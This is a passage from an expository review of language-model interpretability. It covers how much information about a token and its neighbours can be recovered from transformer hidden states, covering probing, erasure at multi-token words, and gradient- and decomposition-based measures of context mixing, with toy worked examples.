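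Voita and colleagues sorted 5 million vectors from each layer into 10,000 clusters and estimated how much information a vector's cluster gives about the token at its own position. To test for neighbouring tokens, they took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words and checked whether the occurrences with the most similar vectors also had the same word before or after them.

In the next-token model, information about each position's own token and the preceding token decreased towards the top layer, while information about the following token increased. In the masked-token model, neighbouring tokens became more important up to the second layer and less important afterwards. Information about the position's own token decreased at first but increased again in the top two layers. The translation encoder, whose vectors do not have to produce predictions directly, lost much less information about each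 position's own token.

The masked-token model regains information about a position's own token through a kind of prediction. When the researchers replaced some input tokens at random, the higher layers contained less information about the replacement and more about the original. If "carrot" replaced "York", for example, the top layers would tend to encode "York", which the model can infer only from the surrounding words.

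In both encoders and decoders, the hidden states in the top layers move towards the token that the model has to output. A decoder outputs the next token, so information about both the current token and the preceding one can fade. An encoder trained on masked tokens outputs the token at the current position, so mainly information about the neighbours fades. This account agrees with the finding that neighbouring tokens become harder to recover with depth in BERT.

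*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) gives more recent evidence that the training objective affects how much of the input can be recovered. It tested how much of an input a second network could reconstruct from a trained model's encoding. Training to predict the next token added little to what an untrained model retained, whereas training to reproduce the input added much more. This is consistent with the large improvement Kim found after training, because a vector can keep the preceding token and still lose most of a text of several hundred tokens.

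The 2019 study and Kim's disagree about timing. In the older next-token model, the preceding token becomes steadily less important at higher layers, but in Kim's decoder it remains easy to read until layer 10. The difference in methods could explain this. Similarity depends on the whole vector, so information about the preceding token that takes up only a few directions may barely affect which vectors are closest. A trained probe can find those directions and ignore the rest.

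The training text could matter too. Voita and colleagues used separate sentences, in which few pairs of tokens occur twice. Kim's models processed sequences of 4,096 tokens, in which phrases repeat more often. A record of the preceding token helps a model copy those phrases, so training is more likely to preserve that record.

Evidence from encoders is mixed on whether a token's own identity becomes harder to recover with depth. Li and Subramani found that the accuracy of linear classifiers fell with depth in both encoders and decoders, and one of the steepest declines, from about 90% to 30%, was in the encoder DeBERTa-v3-large. Brunner and colleagues found 93% accuracy in BERT's last layer, but their probes chose only among the tokens of one sentence pair, while Li and Subramani's classifiers chose among thousands of dictionary forms. Only the 2019 comparison varied the training objective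 while holding the architecture and text constant, but it used small models and trained no probes for neighbouring tokens.

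## Words and names made of several tokens

Kim's layer-by-layer measurements average over whole texts, so they treat "New" before "York" like any other preceding token. But when a token ends a name or a split word, the tokens just before it are part of the same name or word.

The tokens that make up a word or name often mean nothing by themselves. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, a 2023 Meta model, splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these tokens means "north" or "east". The same tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into two tokens and "hawaii" into four. To treat "northeastern" as one adjective, the model has to combine its tokens, a process researchers call detokenization. A causal decoder can usually complete this process only at the last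 token, "astern". It has to happen in the early layers for later layers to use the word's meaning.

### Probes at the ends of words and names

Earlier studies had found that facts about a subject such as the Space Needle are concentrated in the hidden state at the last token of its name. Feucht and colleagues tested whether that hidden state also encodes the name's other tokens. For every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, they trained a separate linear probe to predict the token at each offset from -3 to +1. Each probe's prediction can be any token in the model's vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in Llama-2 and 128,000 in Llama-3. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public text collection.

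On unseen text from the Pile, a position's own token and the preceding ones became gradually harder to recover in deeper layers, but the drop in accuracy was much steeper at the ends of names. The researchers tested Llama-2-7b on 5,063 short factual prompts that it answered correctly, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica". Accuracy for both the position's own token and the preceding tokens dropped sharply in the early layers at the last token of the subject's name, but not elsewhere in the prompts. The researchers call this drop erasure, and also found it at the last tokens of 80,606 multi-token words from 500 Wikipedia articles, and in Llama-3-8b.

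The fall also depended on position within the name, and was much smaller at first and middle tokens. When the subject was a single token, the probes still recovered the preceding token, which is also at offset -1 but outside the name, nearly 100% of the time. However, the prompts follow short templates, so the token before a name may be easy to guess, and the study has no bigram baseline to correct for this.

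### The erasure score

Feucht and colleagues turned the pattern into a score for any sequence of n tokens. A high score means that the sequence's own tokens become harder to recover between layer 1 and layer 9 (counting from zero), while the tokens before it do not:

score = [drop(last, 0) + sum over t of (± drop(t, -1) ± drop(t, -2))] / (1 + 2n)

The index t runs over the tokens in the sequence. The term drop(t, i) is the probability that the probe for offset i gives the correct token when it reads position t at layer 1, minus the same probability at layer 9. The sign is plus if the token the probe is meant to recover lies inside the sequence and minus if it comes before it. The first term measures the last position's loss of its own token, and the divisor is the number of drops in the formula.

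For "New York" in the example sentence, with invented probabilities, the calculation is:

| Position read | Token to recover | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Drop | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| York | York | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| York | New | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.60 | +0.60 |
| York | to | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | -0.05 |
| New | to | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 | -0.05 |
| New | moved | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.10 | -0.10 |

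The sum is 1.00, and dividing by 5 gives a score of 0.20. The minus signs help find where a word begins. For "York last", the token "New" lies outside the sequence, so its drop of 0.60 at "York" would lower the score.

The formula also limits the score that erasure alone can produce. A two-token sequence has two drops inside it and three outside, so if nothing outside changed, its score could be at most 2/5, or 0.40. Yet the two-token sequence "storm" averaged 0.72 in Llama-2-7b. That is possible only if the tokens before the word became easier to recover between the two layers, with their three probabilities rising by at least 1.58 in total. Nine of the ten highest-scoring sequences from the Pile exceed the limit for their length. At least in these extreme cases, neighbours outside the word became easier to recover while those inside it became harder.

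### How well the score finds words

To extract a list of words from a model, Feucht and colleagues scored every possible sequence in a document, kept the highest-scoring one, discarded any that overlapped with it, and continued down the ranking. They then collected the multi-token sequences that appeared more than once.

From 500 Wikipedia articles, this produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama-2-7b. Of these, 30.6% were multi-token words and 14.3% were names, 44.9% in all. The sequences include "Mediterranean" and "North Dakota", but also errors such as "enn State" and "the Park". Recall was very low, at 1.6% of the multi-token words in the articles. On text from the Pile, 29.7% of the sequences were words or names.

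The method did far worse on Llama-3-8b. It produced about 900 sequences from the same articles, but only 5% were words or names, and recall was at most 0.1%. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama-3 has to assemble words less often because its vocabulary is four times the size of Llama-2's, and that it instead groups tokens into longer units. The sequences "gold medalists" and "by per capita income" fit this explanation, but "order of the NK" does not. Weaker probes could be another reason, since the training sample contains about 13 tokens per vocabulary entry for Llama-2 but only about three for Llama-3, and rare tokens appear even less often.

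Nobody has a correct list of the model's units, so some sequences that look like mistakes may be real units. Even so, the score is too unreliable to show whether a particular hidden state has gone through this process. The average difference between the ends of words and other positions is much stronger evidence.

### Erased or stored differently

"Erasure" is too strong a word for what linear probes can establish, because the information may only have changed form, as in the last layers of Kim's decoder.

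Feucht and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that the probes had seen too few names in training. If so, accuracy should also have dropped sharply at the first and middle tokens of names, but it did not. They also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the probes' training text. The median count was zero for sequences both inside and outside names, and the effect remained after they removed the few common sequences outside names.

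Even with these checks, a probe could miss information at the ends of words, because it learns one set of directions for all positions. If a model records the preceding token one way at most positions and another way at the ends of words, the probe will mainly learn the more common way. Training a separate probe on the last tokens of words would test whether the model does this.

The loss of information about the current token could also lower a probe's accuracy for neighbouring tokens. A probe at "astern" might predict "he" simply because the two often occur together. Once "astern" itself becomes hard to decode, accuracy for "he" would fall too, even if attention had never copied "he" to that position.

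Later work shows that a stronger decoder can often recover a word's tokens. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) used Llama-2-7b as the decoder. They took the vector at the last token of a multi-token word and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, which are within the range over which the erasure score measures a drop, the model reproduced every token correctly for 64% of words. It could recover 77.4% of words from at least one layer.

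Llama-2-7b has learned how to write "northeastern", so it could produce all four tokens from a vector that identifies the whole word without holding a copy of each piece. Kaplan and colleagues propose that models have an inner lexicon, a store of known words that extends beyond the tokenizer's vocabulary. In one test, a simple classifier told real words from shuffled pieces with up to 89% accuracy when it used the vector at the last token. At the second-to-last token, where the word was still incomplete, it reached only 61%.

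The inner lexicon could also explain why a hidden state loses information about its own token. Kaplan and colleagues artificially split single-token words, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the vector at the last piece with the model's input embeddings. By layer 15, the vector was closest to the embedding of the whole word ("cats" rather than "ts") in more than 80% of cases.

Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, gave models the vector from the last token of a name, together with one trained vector that prompts them to write the name out. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly. Phi-2 did about as well as any model on names, but it reproduced only 9% of random three-token sequences from the same texts. This gap suggests that its vectors don't keep usable copies of all recent tokens.

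Part of the gap comes from guessing. Phi-2 could reproduce 33% of names from the last token's embedding alone, before any attention, helped by the roughly 13% of names that are a single token. The layers therefore account for about half of its success. How often a name appeared in the training data mattered more than its length, as one would expect if the model must have learned a name to write it.

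From the vector for "Rangoon", Phi-2 produced "Yangon", another name for the same city. This error also suggests that the vector represents the city, since a copy of the original tokens would be unlikely to produce that answer. Other errors, such as "GLIS" for "IGLS", suggest that some spelling survives without its order. These errors are not due to a lack of space in the vector, since Morand and colleagues could train artificial vectors from which the model reproduced almost any name.

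Hidden states also keep some information about a word's written form. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, transformed Llama-2-7b's hidden states with the combined output-value matrices of 80 heads that copy exact tokens. This made spelling patterns clearer. For example, "coding" minus "code" plus "dance" came out near "dancing". Using 80 heads that copy meanings instead raised accuracy on analogies such as "Athens" minus "Greece" plus "China" from 47% to 80%. So one vector holds information about both spelling and meaning, and different heads can read each. But many of the spelling tasks concern word endings, which may come from the token at that position, so they don't show that information about the word's earlier tokens remains.

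These results suggest that, at least for familiar words, the model changes how it encodes the identities of a word's tokens rather than erasing them completely. The vector at the last token seems to identify the word well enough for the model to spell it, while information about each separate token becomes weaker or harder to extract. Nobody has yet measured how much of that information a non-linear probe could recover.

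### How the pieces become a word

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced the process in Llama-2-7b by splitting words that normally have one token and comparing the resulting vectors with those of the unsplit words. "Poor", split as "po" and "or", reaches a cosine similarity of 0.91 with its unsplit vector near the end of the network. "Error", split as "err" and "or", reaches only 0.48.

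"Error" and "poor" both end in "or", so any difference between their vectors at "or" must come from the first piece. Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output at "or" from the "poor" run into the "error" run. Across 6,409 such pairs, this moved the vector 53% of the way towards the other word's target. They then tried pairs that share the first piece, such as "folder" and "food", both split after "fo". For these pairs, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the second layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention thus brings in information about the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the current token.

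Kaplan and colleagues also found that recovering the whole word depends on the MLPs. In words split into tokens such as "eat" and "ing", they removed the MLP outputs that resembled the whole word. Recovery fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little effect.

Longer words give direct evidence that information is relayed through the positions in between, as described earlier. Busigin and Pinter replaced the vectors at a word's middle tokens with those from a word that had the same middle tokens but a different first token. Any resulting drop in the last token's similarity to the target therefore had to come from information the middle positions had received through attention. Similarity fell by up to 9% in three-token words and up to 21% in five-token words. Two-token words needed about three layers to get most of the way to their target, and six-token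 words needed about seven.

The same division of labour appeared in all 12 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, although it took more layers in models with learned position vectors (5 to 10) than in those with rotary encoding (1 to 5). *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) shows that some aspects of the process can be seen in a model's weights without running it on any text. The main limitation of the 2026 experiments is that they cover only words that have their own token and were split artificially. A name like "Mandelbrot" has no single token to compare the result with.

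In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split text into single characters. They counted an original token as recovered if its embedding was among the five closest to any hidden state in a layer. At the best layer, they recovered about 96% of tokens in Gemma-2-9B, but only 51% to 55% in Qwen2.5-7B. When they blocked attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers, recovery fell in all three models they tested. They left attention to the surrounding text intact, so combining the characters depends specifically on neighbours within the word.

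### Copying by token and by word

If the hidden state at a word's last token represents the whole word, attention heads can copy the word in one step. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found heads that do this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They call them concept induction heads, to distinguish them from the already known token induction heads. Suppose a text contains "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", and the model is about to write the word again. Token induction heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, while concept induction heads attend to "ane", where the whole word is available.

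Removing the strongest token heads from Llama-2-7b left it unable to copy lists of random tokens, but it could still translate words and copy English words. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it should have repeated, changing "comments to his lines" into "comments on his lines". Removing the strongest concept heads instead made the model worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but did not affect exact copying.

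Concept heads also carry a word's meaning independently of its spelling. The researchers took the heads' outputs while the model translated a word from Spanish into Italian, and inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then often wrote the Chinese translation of the first word.

To copy "ane" after "p", a token head relies on the record of "p" at "ane", the last token of the word. If early layers erased that record completely, token-by-token copying should fail at the last token of every familiar word. The experiment did not test this, because it scored only the first token of each copied word.

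### Same distance, different word

The token at offset -1 can therefore be part of the same word or a separate word. Kaplan and colleagues compared the two cases by measuring attention in Llama-2-7b. In the first two or three layers, the second token of a two-token word attends to the preceding token much more than a single-token word does, but in later layers it attends to the preceding token less than a single-token word does.

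Busigin and Pinter found a similar contrast in the effect of that attention. On a measure suited to both cases, copying the second layer's attention output closed 50.8% of the gap for split words, but only 6.2% for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". The difference may partly reflect the choice of pairs, since "the" and "a" add little to the meaning of "cat". The measure also shows how much the earlier token affects the later vector, not whether a probe could identify that token from the vector.

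A neighbouring token can be easier or harder to recover when it belongs to the same word, depending on the method used. After the early layers, linear probes do worse on pieces of the same word. A model prompted to write out the tokens does much better on names than on random sequences, because it can use stored information about the name. A linear probe can therefore score poorly at recovering "New" from the vector at "York" even when that vector clearly identifies New York.

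This also affects how to interpret probe results by distance. At the end of a three-token name, offsets -1 and -2 fall inside the name and offset -3 falls outside it, so a linear probe might recover the farthest token most easily. Averages over a text mix such positions with ordinary ones, in proportions that depend on the tokenizer. In the Wikipedia articles that Feucht and colleagues used in 2024, about 31% of Llama-2-7b's tokens came at the end of a multi-token word. That figure is somewhat inflated because they split words at spaces, so a single-token word with a comma attached counts as a multi-token word.

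## How much a neighbour contributes and how well it can be recovered

A token's influence on a hidden state does not determine how well the token can be recovered from it. Brunner and colleagues measured both in BERT in 2019. By the last layer, a position's own token accounts for about a tenth of the influence on its hidden state, but a linear probe still identifies the token 93% of the time.

### Measuring contribution with gradients

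Brunner and colleagues estimate a token's contribution from derivatives, which measure how much the hidden state at one position would change if the starting vector at another changed very slightly:

contribution of i to j = ‖∂h(j)/∂x(i)‖ / sum over k of ‖∂h(j)/∂x(k)‖

Here h(j) is the hidden state at position j after the chosen layer, x(i) is the starting vector at position i, and k runs over all input tokens. Each derivative is a grid of numbers, 768 by 768 in the smaller BERT, with one entry for each pairing of a hidden-state coordinate with an input coordinate. The norm, written ‖ ‖, reduces the grid to a single number that measures its size. Dividing by the sum of these norms over all input tokens turns them into shares that add up to 100%.

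For a small example, let the vectors have two coordinates and let the norm be the square root of the sum of squared entries. With invented derivatives for the hidden state at "York":

| Input token | Derivative (first row; second row) | Norm | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| York | 3, 0; 0, 4 | √(9 + 16) = 5 | 50% |
| New | 1, 2; 2, 0 | √(1 + 4 + 4) = 3 | 30% |
| to | 0, 2; 0, 0 | √4 = 2 | 20% |

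The norm measures the size of each effect but not its direction, so "New" would get the same 30% regardless of which parts of the vector it influenced.

The full calculation needs a separate backward pass for every coordinate of the hidden state, which takes a lot of compute in large models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) instead measures influence on the final hidden state along one chosen direction, such as the embedding of a particular output token. This needs only one backward pass to cover all input positions.

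### Contribution and recovery in BERT

These are the results for BERT on the paraphrase sentences:

| After layer | Median contribution of the own token | Positions where another token contributes more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

The last median is large compared with an equal split, which would give each of the 58 tokens in an average sentence pair 1.7%. The shares also depend on input length, and tokens contributed slightly more to their own positions in a second dataset, where sentences average 11 tokens. In the later layers, nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs contribute more to their own positions than determiners, prepositions and pronouns do.

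Among the other tokens, the immediate neighbours contribute most per token, on average, in the first, middle and last layers. Their contribution peaks in the early layers, while that of tokens more than ten places away peaks in the late ones. Distant tokens are far more numerous, so together they can contribute more than the two adjacent ones.

Individual positions can differ a lot from the average. In a sentence about a company's "long-term growth strategy", the vector at "long" draws heavily on "term", two places away, but draws little on the hyphen between them. The vector at the verb "fit" draws on its neighbours in the first layers and on its object, "strategy", in later layers.

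Gradient measurements in newer models also show that influence falls with distance. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that the influence of earlier tokens on a causal decoder's predictions falls slowly, close to a power law, and more slowly in larger models. Under a power law, each doubling of the distance reduces influence by the same factor, so there is no sharp cutoff after two or three tokens.

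Up to about layer 4, BERT's hidden states stay so close to their starting vectors that a nearest-embedding search recovers each position's own token without any training. The search then gets steadily worse, but a trained linear probe still recovers 93% of tokens at layer 12. Both methods choose only among the tokens of one sentence pair. At layer 12, the probe fails at 7% of positions, while another token contributes more than the position's own token at 30%. So at 23% of positions or more, the probe recovers the position's own token even though another token contributes more.

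Brunner and colleagues also tested each probe on layers it was not trained on. A probe trained on layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. A probe trained on layer 12 was more accurate on earlier layers than on layer 12 itself. A plausible explanation is that later layers overwrite some of the directions that identify the token, and the layer-12 probe has learned to use only those that remain.

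### Faint records and strong influences

A toy model shows how the two measures can separate. Represent each token by one number, with "York" as 3, "New" as 2 and "to" as 4. Suppose the residual stream keeps the own token in the first coordinate, while an attention head writes ten times the sum of the two preceding tokens into the second:

hidden state at "York" = (3, 10 × 2 + 10 × 4) = (3, 60)

The derivatives have sizes 1, 10 and 10, so "York" contributes 4.8% and the other two tokens contribute 47.6% each. However, a probe can recover only "York", by reading the first coordinate. It can't recover the other two because different pairs of values give the same 60. For example, 1 and 5 would also give 60, as would 4 and 2 instead of 2 and 4.

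A neighbour can also contribute very little and still be recovered exactly. If the head instead writes 0.01 times "New" into the second coordinate and nothing else, the hidden state is (3, 0.02). "New" now contributes only 1%, but multiplying the second coordinate by 100 recovers its number exactly. The size of the contribution matters only relative to whatever else varies in the same direction. If other tokens added random amounts of around 0.1 there, the information about "New" would be lost.

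A neighbouring token can also strongly influence a hidden state without being identifiable from it, if an attention head passes on only a general feature, such as the fact that the preceding word is an adjective.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to classify two features of its input, one simple and one complicated. In the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variation and the complicated one about 5%. The network's final step, which is linear, still classified both perfectly on new data. This shows that a probe's success need not depend on how much of the variation a feature explains, though the network was not a language model and the features were not tokens.

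The same distinction explains how context can grow with depth in BERT while the identities of neighbours become harder to recover. Going by the medians, the combined share of all tokens other than the position's own rises from about 69% after the first layer to 89% after the last. With depth, more of that influence comes from distant tokens, and the vectors that attention adds are already mixtures. As more inputs are added to the same limited space, more of them become like "New" and "to" in the toy model, where both affect the result but neither can be separated out. MLPs can add to this by turning "New" and "York" into features of the city.

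A position's own token is easier to recover, probably because BERT's training requires it to output the token at each position. Brunner and colleagues leave open how mixing relates to recovery, so this explanation fits their figures but has not been tested on them.

### What a gradient leaves out

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that a gradient measures sensitivity and ignores the input vector itself. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is tanh(5b), where b is 1 for "New" and -1 for "Old". The tanh function levels off at 1 and -1, so the slope of tanh(5b) at b = 1 is only 0.0009, and the gradient measure gives "New" almost no contribution. But swapping "New" for "Old" moves the coordinate from almost 1 to almost -1, so a probe can easily tell the two words apart.

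If a network were linear, multiplying the derivative for each input vector by that vector and adding the results would reproduce the output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, found that this fails for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 with ordinary derivatives. It works, with an error of about one part in a million, if the calculation holds the attention weights, the normalisation scales and the non-linear part of each MLP fixed at their values for the input text. The adjusted derivatives account for what is in one particular vector, but they do not predict what would happen with a different token.

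Another remedy is integrated gradients, which adds up the derivatives along a path from a baseline to the actual input. In the tanh example, a path from b = 0 to b = 1 gives "New" a contribution of almost 1. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) applied this method to BERT one layer at a time and found that the results depend heavily on the baseline. If the baseline is the vector at the receiving position, that position's own contribution is zero by construction and must be estimated separately. With a baseline of zero, the contributions in one example sentence were mostly local in the first layer and much more even from layer 9 onwards.

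The objection therefore holds for content. The BERT percentages measure how much a hidden state responds to small changes in each input, so a neighbour with a low percentage may still be clearly encoded in that state.

### Splitting a hidden state by input token

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, divide a causal decoder's hidden state into one vector per input token, plus a remainder:

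hidden state at "York" = part from "She" + ... + part from "New" + part from "York" + bias term

At the start, the whole vector at each position belongs to its own token. The method then passes every part through the layers separately:

1. It divides each part by the scale that normalisation used for the complete vector.
2. It mixes the parts from different positions with the model's actual attention weights.
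3. In the MLP, it replaces each curved activation function with the straight line that touches it at the actual input. The slope applies to every part, and the intercept goes into the bias term.

The parts and the bias term add up exactly to the original hidden state. To measure a token's importance, Oh and Schuler subtract its part from the model's output scores and record how far the log probability of the next token falls. In a 125-million-parameter OPT model, this measure correlated only weakly with attention weights and with gradients of the next token's log probability. The correlation with gradients is weak partly because they shrink towards zero when the model gives the correct token a probability near one. But the measure depends on the next token. If "New" doesn't affect the probability of "last" after "York", its importance is zero even if the hidden state encodes it perfectly.

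An exact sum does not make the individual parts unique. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, also freeze the attention weights, but they divide each MLP neuron's output among the tokens with a softmax. Suppose "York" supplies 2 to a neuron's input, "New" supplies 1 and "to" supplies 0, and the neuron simply outputs the total, 3:

| Method | York | New | to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
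| Softmax | 2.00 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Both rows add up to 3, but the softmax gives "to" a share of an output that "to" did not affect. The share of a hidden state attributed to "New" therefore depends on the rule for dividing the MLP outputs.

Even if everyone agreed on how to decompose a hidden state into each token's contribution, the decomposition would not show that a probe can recover the neighbour. In the toy model, the contributions are (3, 0) from "York", (0, 20) from "New" and (0, 40) from "to". Calculating them requires the input text, but a probe is given only their sum, (3, 60).

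### Removing one position or comparing lengths

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes value zeroing, which works on one layer at a time. To measure how much "York" depends on "New", it sets the value vector at "New" to zero in every head, leaves the attention weights unchanged, and runs the rest of the layer. The score is the cosine distance between the new output at "York" and the original one. It includes the effect of the MLP and measures the result of a finite change instead of an infinitesimal one. But value zeroing scores positions, so if information about "to" reaches "York" through the position of "New", the score counts it as a contribution from "New".

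The paper tested the method on BERT with sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", masking the verb. Only "pictures" determines whether the verb should be "do" or "does". Across layers, the method's score for the word that determines the verb's form had a correlation of 0.65 with how well a probe could read singular or plural at the masked position. When the score was instead the gradient multiplied by the input, the correlation was -0.96.

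That second figure casts less doubt on the BERT percentages than it seems to, because the paper's gradients are of the final answer with respect to the vectors at each layer. Once the masked position has received the information from "pictures", the vector at "pictures" has little further effect on the answer, so these gradients should shrink as the probe improves. Brunner and colleagues instead took gradients of each hidden state with respect to the original inputs, a method this experiment did not test.

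In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) measured mixing in BERT. They split the output of each attention step, after the residual addition and normalisation, into a part from the position's own vector and a part from all the others, and compared the lengths. The others' share averaged 18.8% per layer, far below the 97.1% that attention weights alone would have suggested. The researchers consider this consistent with the high rate at which a position's own token can be recovered, since each layer changes the vector only a little.

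The 18.8% is hard to compare with the gradient results. It describes a single layer, whose input already contains context, and it leaves out the MLP. The two methods also add up contributions differently. For example, a token's own part might have length 1, and 57 other parts might each have length 0.1 and point in random directions. Adding the lengths, as the gradient measure does with its norms, gives the others a total of 5.7 and the own token a share of 15%. Adding the vectors first lets the others partly cancel, leaving a length of about 0.75, so the own token's share is 57%.

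### Shortening the text

In an Alignment Forum post, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how much nearby tokens influence a hidden state by deleting the rest of the text. They ran texts from the Pile through a model, then ran only the last few tokens up to and including a given position. They subtracted the average hidden state from the two runs' hidden states at that position and calculated the cosine similarity between the results.

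With only five tokens kept, the similarity was high in the early layers, fell gradually until about layer 10 and then levelled off, with a small rise in the last layer. With only the current token and a start marker kept, it was much lower, already after the first layer. Recent tokens therefore affect the vector from the beginning, and it does not stay close to its own token's embedding. With five tokens, the similarity was below 1 in the early layers, so some information from farther back also reaches the vector in those layers.

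Similarity varied with the kind of token. After the first layer, with ten tokens left, it was extremely high for alphabetic tokens other than common words, a group that includes most word fragments. It was lower for common words such as "of" and "the", and lower still for punctuation. The team suggests detokenization as one reason.

The test measures the combined effect of the remaining tokens, and cosine similarity is insensitive to small differences that may identify a neighbour. If "New" produced the vector (1, 0.01) and "Old" produced (1, -0.01), their similarity would be 0.9998, although a probe could use the second coordinate to tell them apart every time. *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models* (2025) uses both truncation and normalised gradients to measure how far context reaches in speech models, which helps because the two methods have different weaknesses.

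### Five measures of one vector

Applied to the toy hidden state (3, 60), the measures disagree about "New". The calculation keeps the attention weights fixed and leaves out normalisation and the subtraction of the average:

| Measure | York | New | to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient contribution | 4.8% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Length of the token's part in the exact decomposition | 3 | 20 | 40 |
| Value zeroing (cosine distance) | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0049 |
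| Similarity to the full vector if the text starts at this token | 0.05 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Recoverable from the vector alone | yes | no | no |

The gradient measure ranks "New" as one of the two main influences. Value zeroing gives it almost no importance, because "to" pushes the vector in the same direction, so removing "New" barely changes the angle. In the truncation test, "New York" appears to account for nearly everything, although "to" contributes two thirds of the second coordinate. The decomposition gives the correct amounts, but they don't show which token a probe could identify.

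A decomposition is more useful when combined with a linear probe. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's coordinates, so applying the same weights to each token's part gives that token's contribution to the score. Hong and colleagues did this with a probe for untruthful content, on questions that came with false information. Masking the 30% of tokens that contributed most raised Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on one benchmark from 10% to 43%. An earlier method, which chose tokens by probing the hidden states at their own positions, reached 26%. The decomposition did better in 10 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

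The same calculation could show which tokens a neighbour probe's prediction depends on. If a probe at "York" predicts "New" mainly from the part of the hidden state traced to "New", attention has probably copied information from that token. If the prediction comes mainly from the part traced to "York" itself, it probably reflects how often "New" precedes "York".

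## When a hidden state can be read as information about its own token

Local reading is a convenient name for the habit, described earlier, of treating whatever a researcher finds in the hidden state at "York" as a fact about "York". Written out, the argument for it would be:

1. The hidden state starts as the embedding of the position's own token.
2. The residual stream carries that embedding forward, because layers add to the vector and do not replace it.
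3. The own token therefore stays recoverable in later layers.
4. So whatever a researcher finds at that position is information about that token.

### Why local reading often works

If a researcher must label each hidden state with one input token, the token at the same position is usually the best choice. Even in BERT's last layer, that token can usually be recovered from the hidden state, and at most positions it still contributes more to it than any other token.

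In some parts of a model, activations can be read as information about their own token alone. Pythia's first MLP runs in parallel with the first attention step, before any information has arrived from other positions, so its output at "dogs" depends only on "dogs". Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature (a direction in that output) that marks plural nouns. They took pairs of prompts such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees", and set the feature's value at "dogs" to its value at "dog". On average, this moved a feature at the end of the prompt that promotes plural verbs 75% of the way to its value in the singular prompt.

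### Testing the argument

The first premise is almost exactly true, but an embedding represents a token, not a word. In Llama-2, the last position of "northeastern" starts as the embedding of the token "astern". In BERT, a masked position starts as the embedding of the mask token, whatever word is hidden. Even a hidden state that perfectly records its own token may therefore reveal little about the word the researcher is studying.

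The second premise is arithmetically true, since the embedding remains one of the terms in the sum. But a term can't always be recovered from a sum. In the earlier two-coordinate example, "York" after "New" and "Town" after "Old" both gave (4, 3), so that result alone isn't enough to identify the token.

In experiments, a token can usually be recovered from its own hidden state. The known exceptions are the ends of multi-token words and names, where linear probes stop being able to recover the token in the early layers, and the last layers of a decoder, where the hidden state comes to resemble the next token. In these cases, the hidden state's own token can be a poor label for it even if no information has leaked in from neighbouring tokens.

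The larger problem is that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. In the earlier four-coordinate example, the vector at "York" held "York" in its first two coordinates and "New" in its last two. All three premises hold there, yet a probe for adjectives could succeed at "York" by using the last two coordinates. The argument needs a further premise, that the position holds information only about its own token, and attention makes that premise false.

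Saying that a vector holds information "about" a token can also mean either that the input token supplied the information or that the information describes the token. If the vector at "sheep" in "these sheep" contains a mark for "plural", the mark describes "sheep", but "these" supplied it.

It is often easy to check whether information in a hidden state came from another token. "Sheep" has the same embedding in "this sheep" and "these sheep", so any difference between its hidden states in the two phrases must have come from another position. The same test cannot show that information came from the token itself. "Dogs" is plural in any context, so the token alone is enough to determine its number, but in "these dogs" a probe may still be using information copied from "these".

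### Attention maps

Above the first layer, an attention map that links "York" to "New" links mixtures of tokens, even though it seems to show one word attending to another.

Induction heads show why it can be misleading to read an attention map as a response to the attended token itself. When a text repeats "New York", an induction head at the second "New" attends to the first "York". The head appears to respond to the word "York", but the match depends on the record of "New" stored at that position. Changing one token of the earlier phrase at a time would show this. If the phrase were "New Jersey", the head should attend to "Jersey" about as strongly, but if it were "Old York", the head would have no match at "York".

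Brunner and colleagues identified another difficulty, which is that different attention weights can have exactly the same effect. Suppose a head's values are single numbers: 1 at "moved", 2 at "to" and 3 at "New". These two sets of weights both produce an output of 2:

| | moved | to | New | Output |
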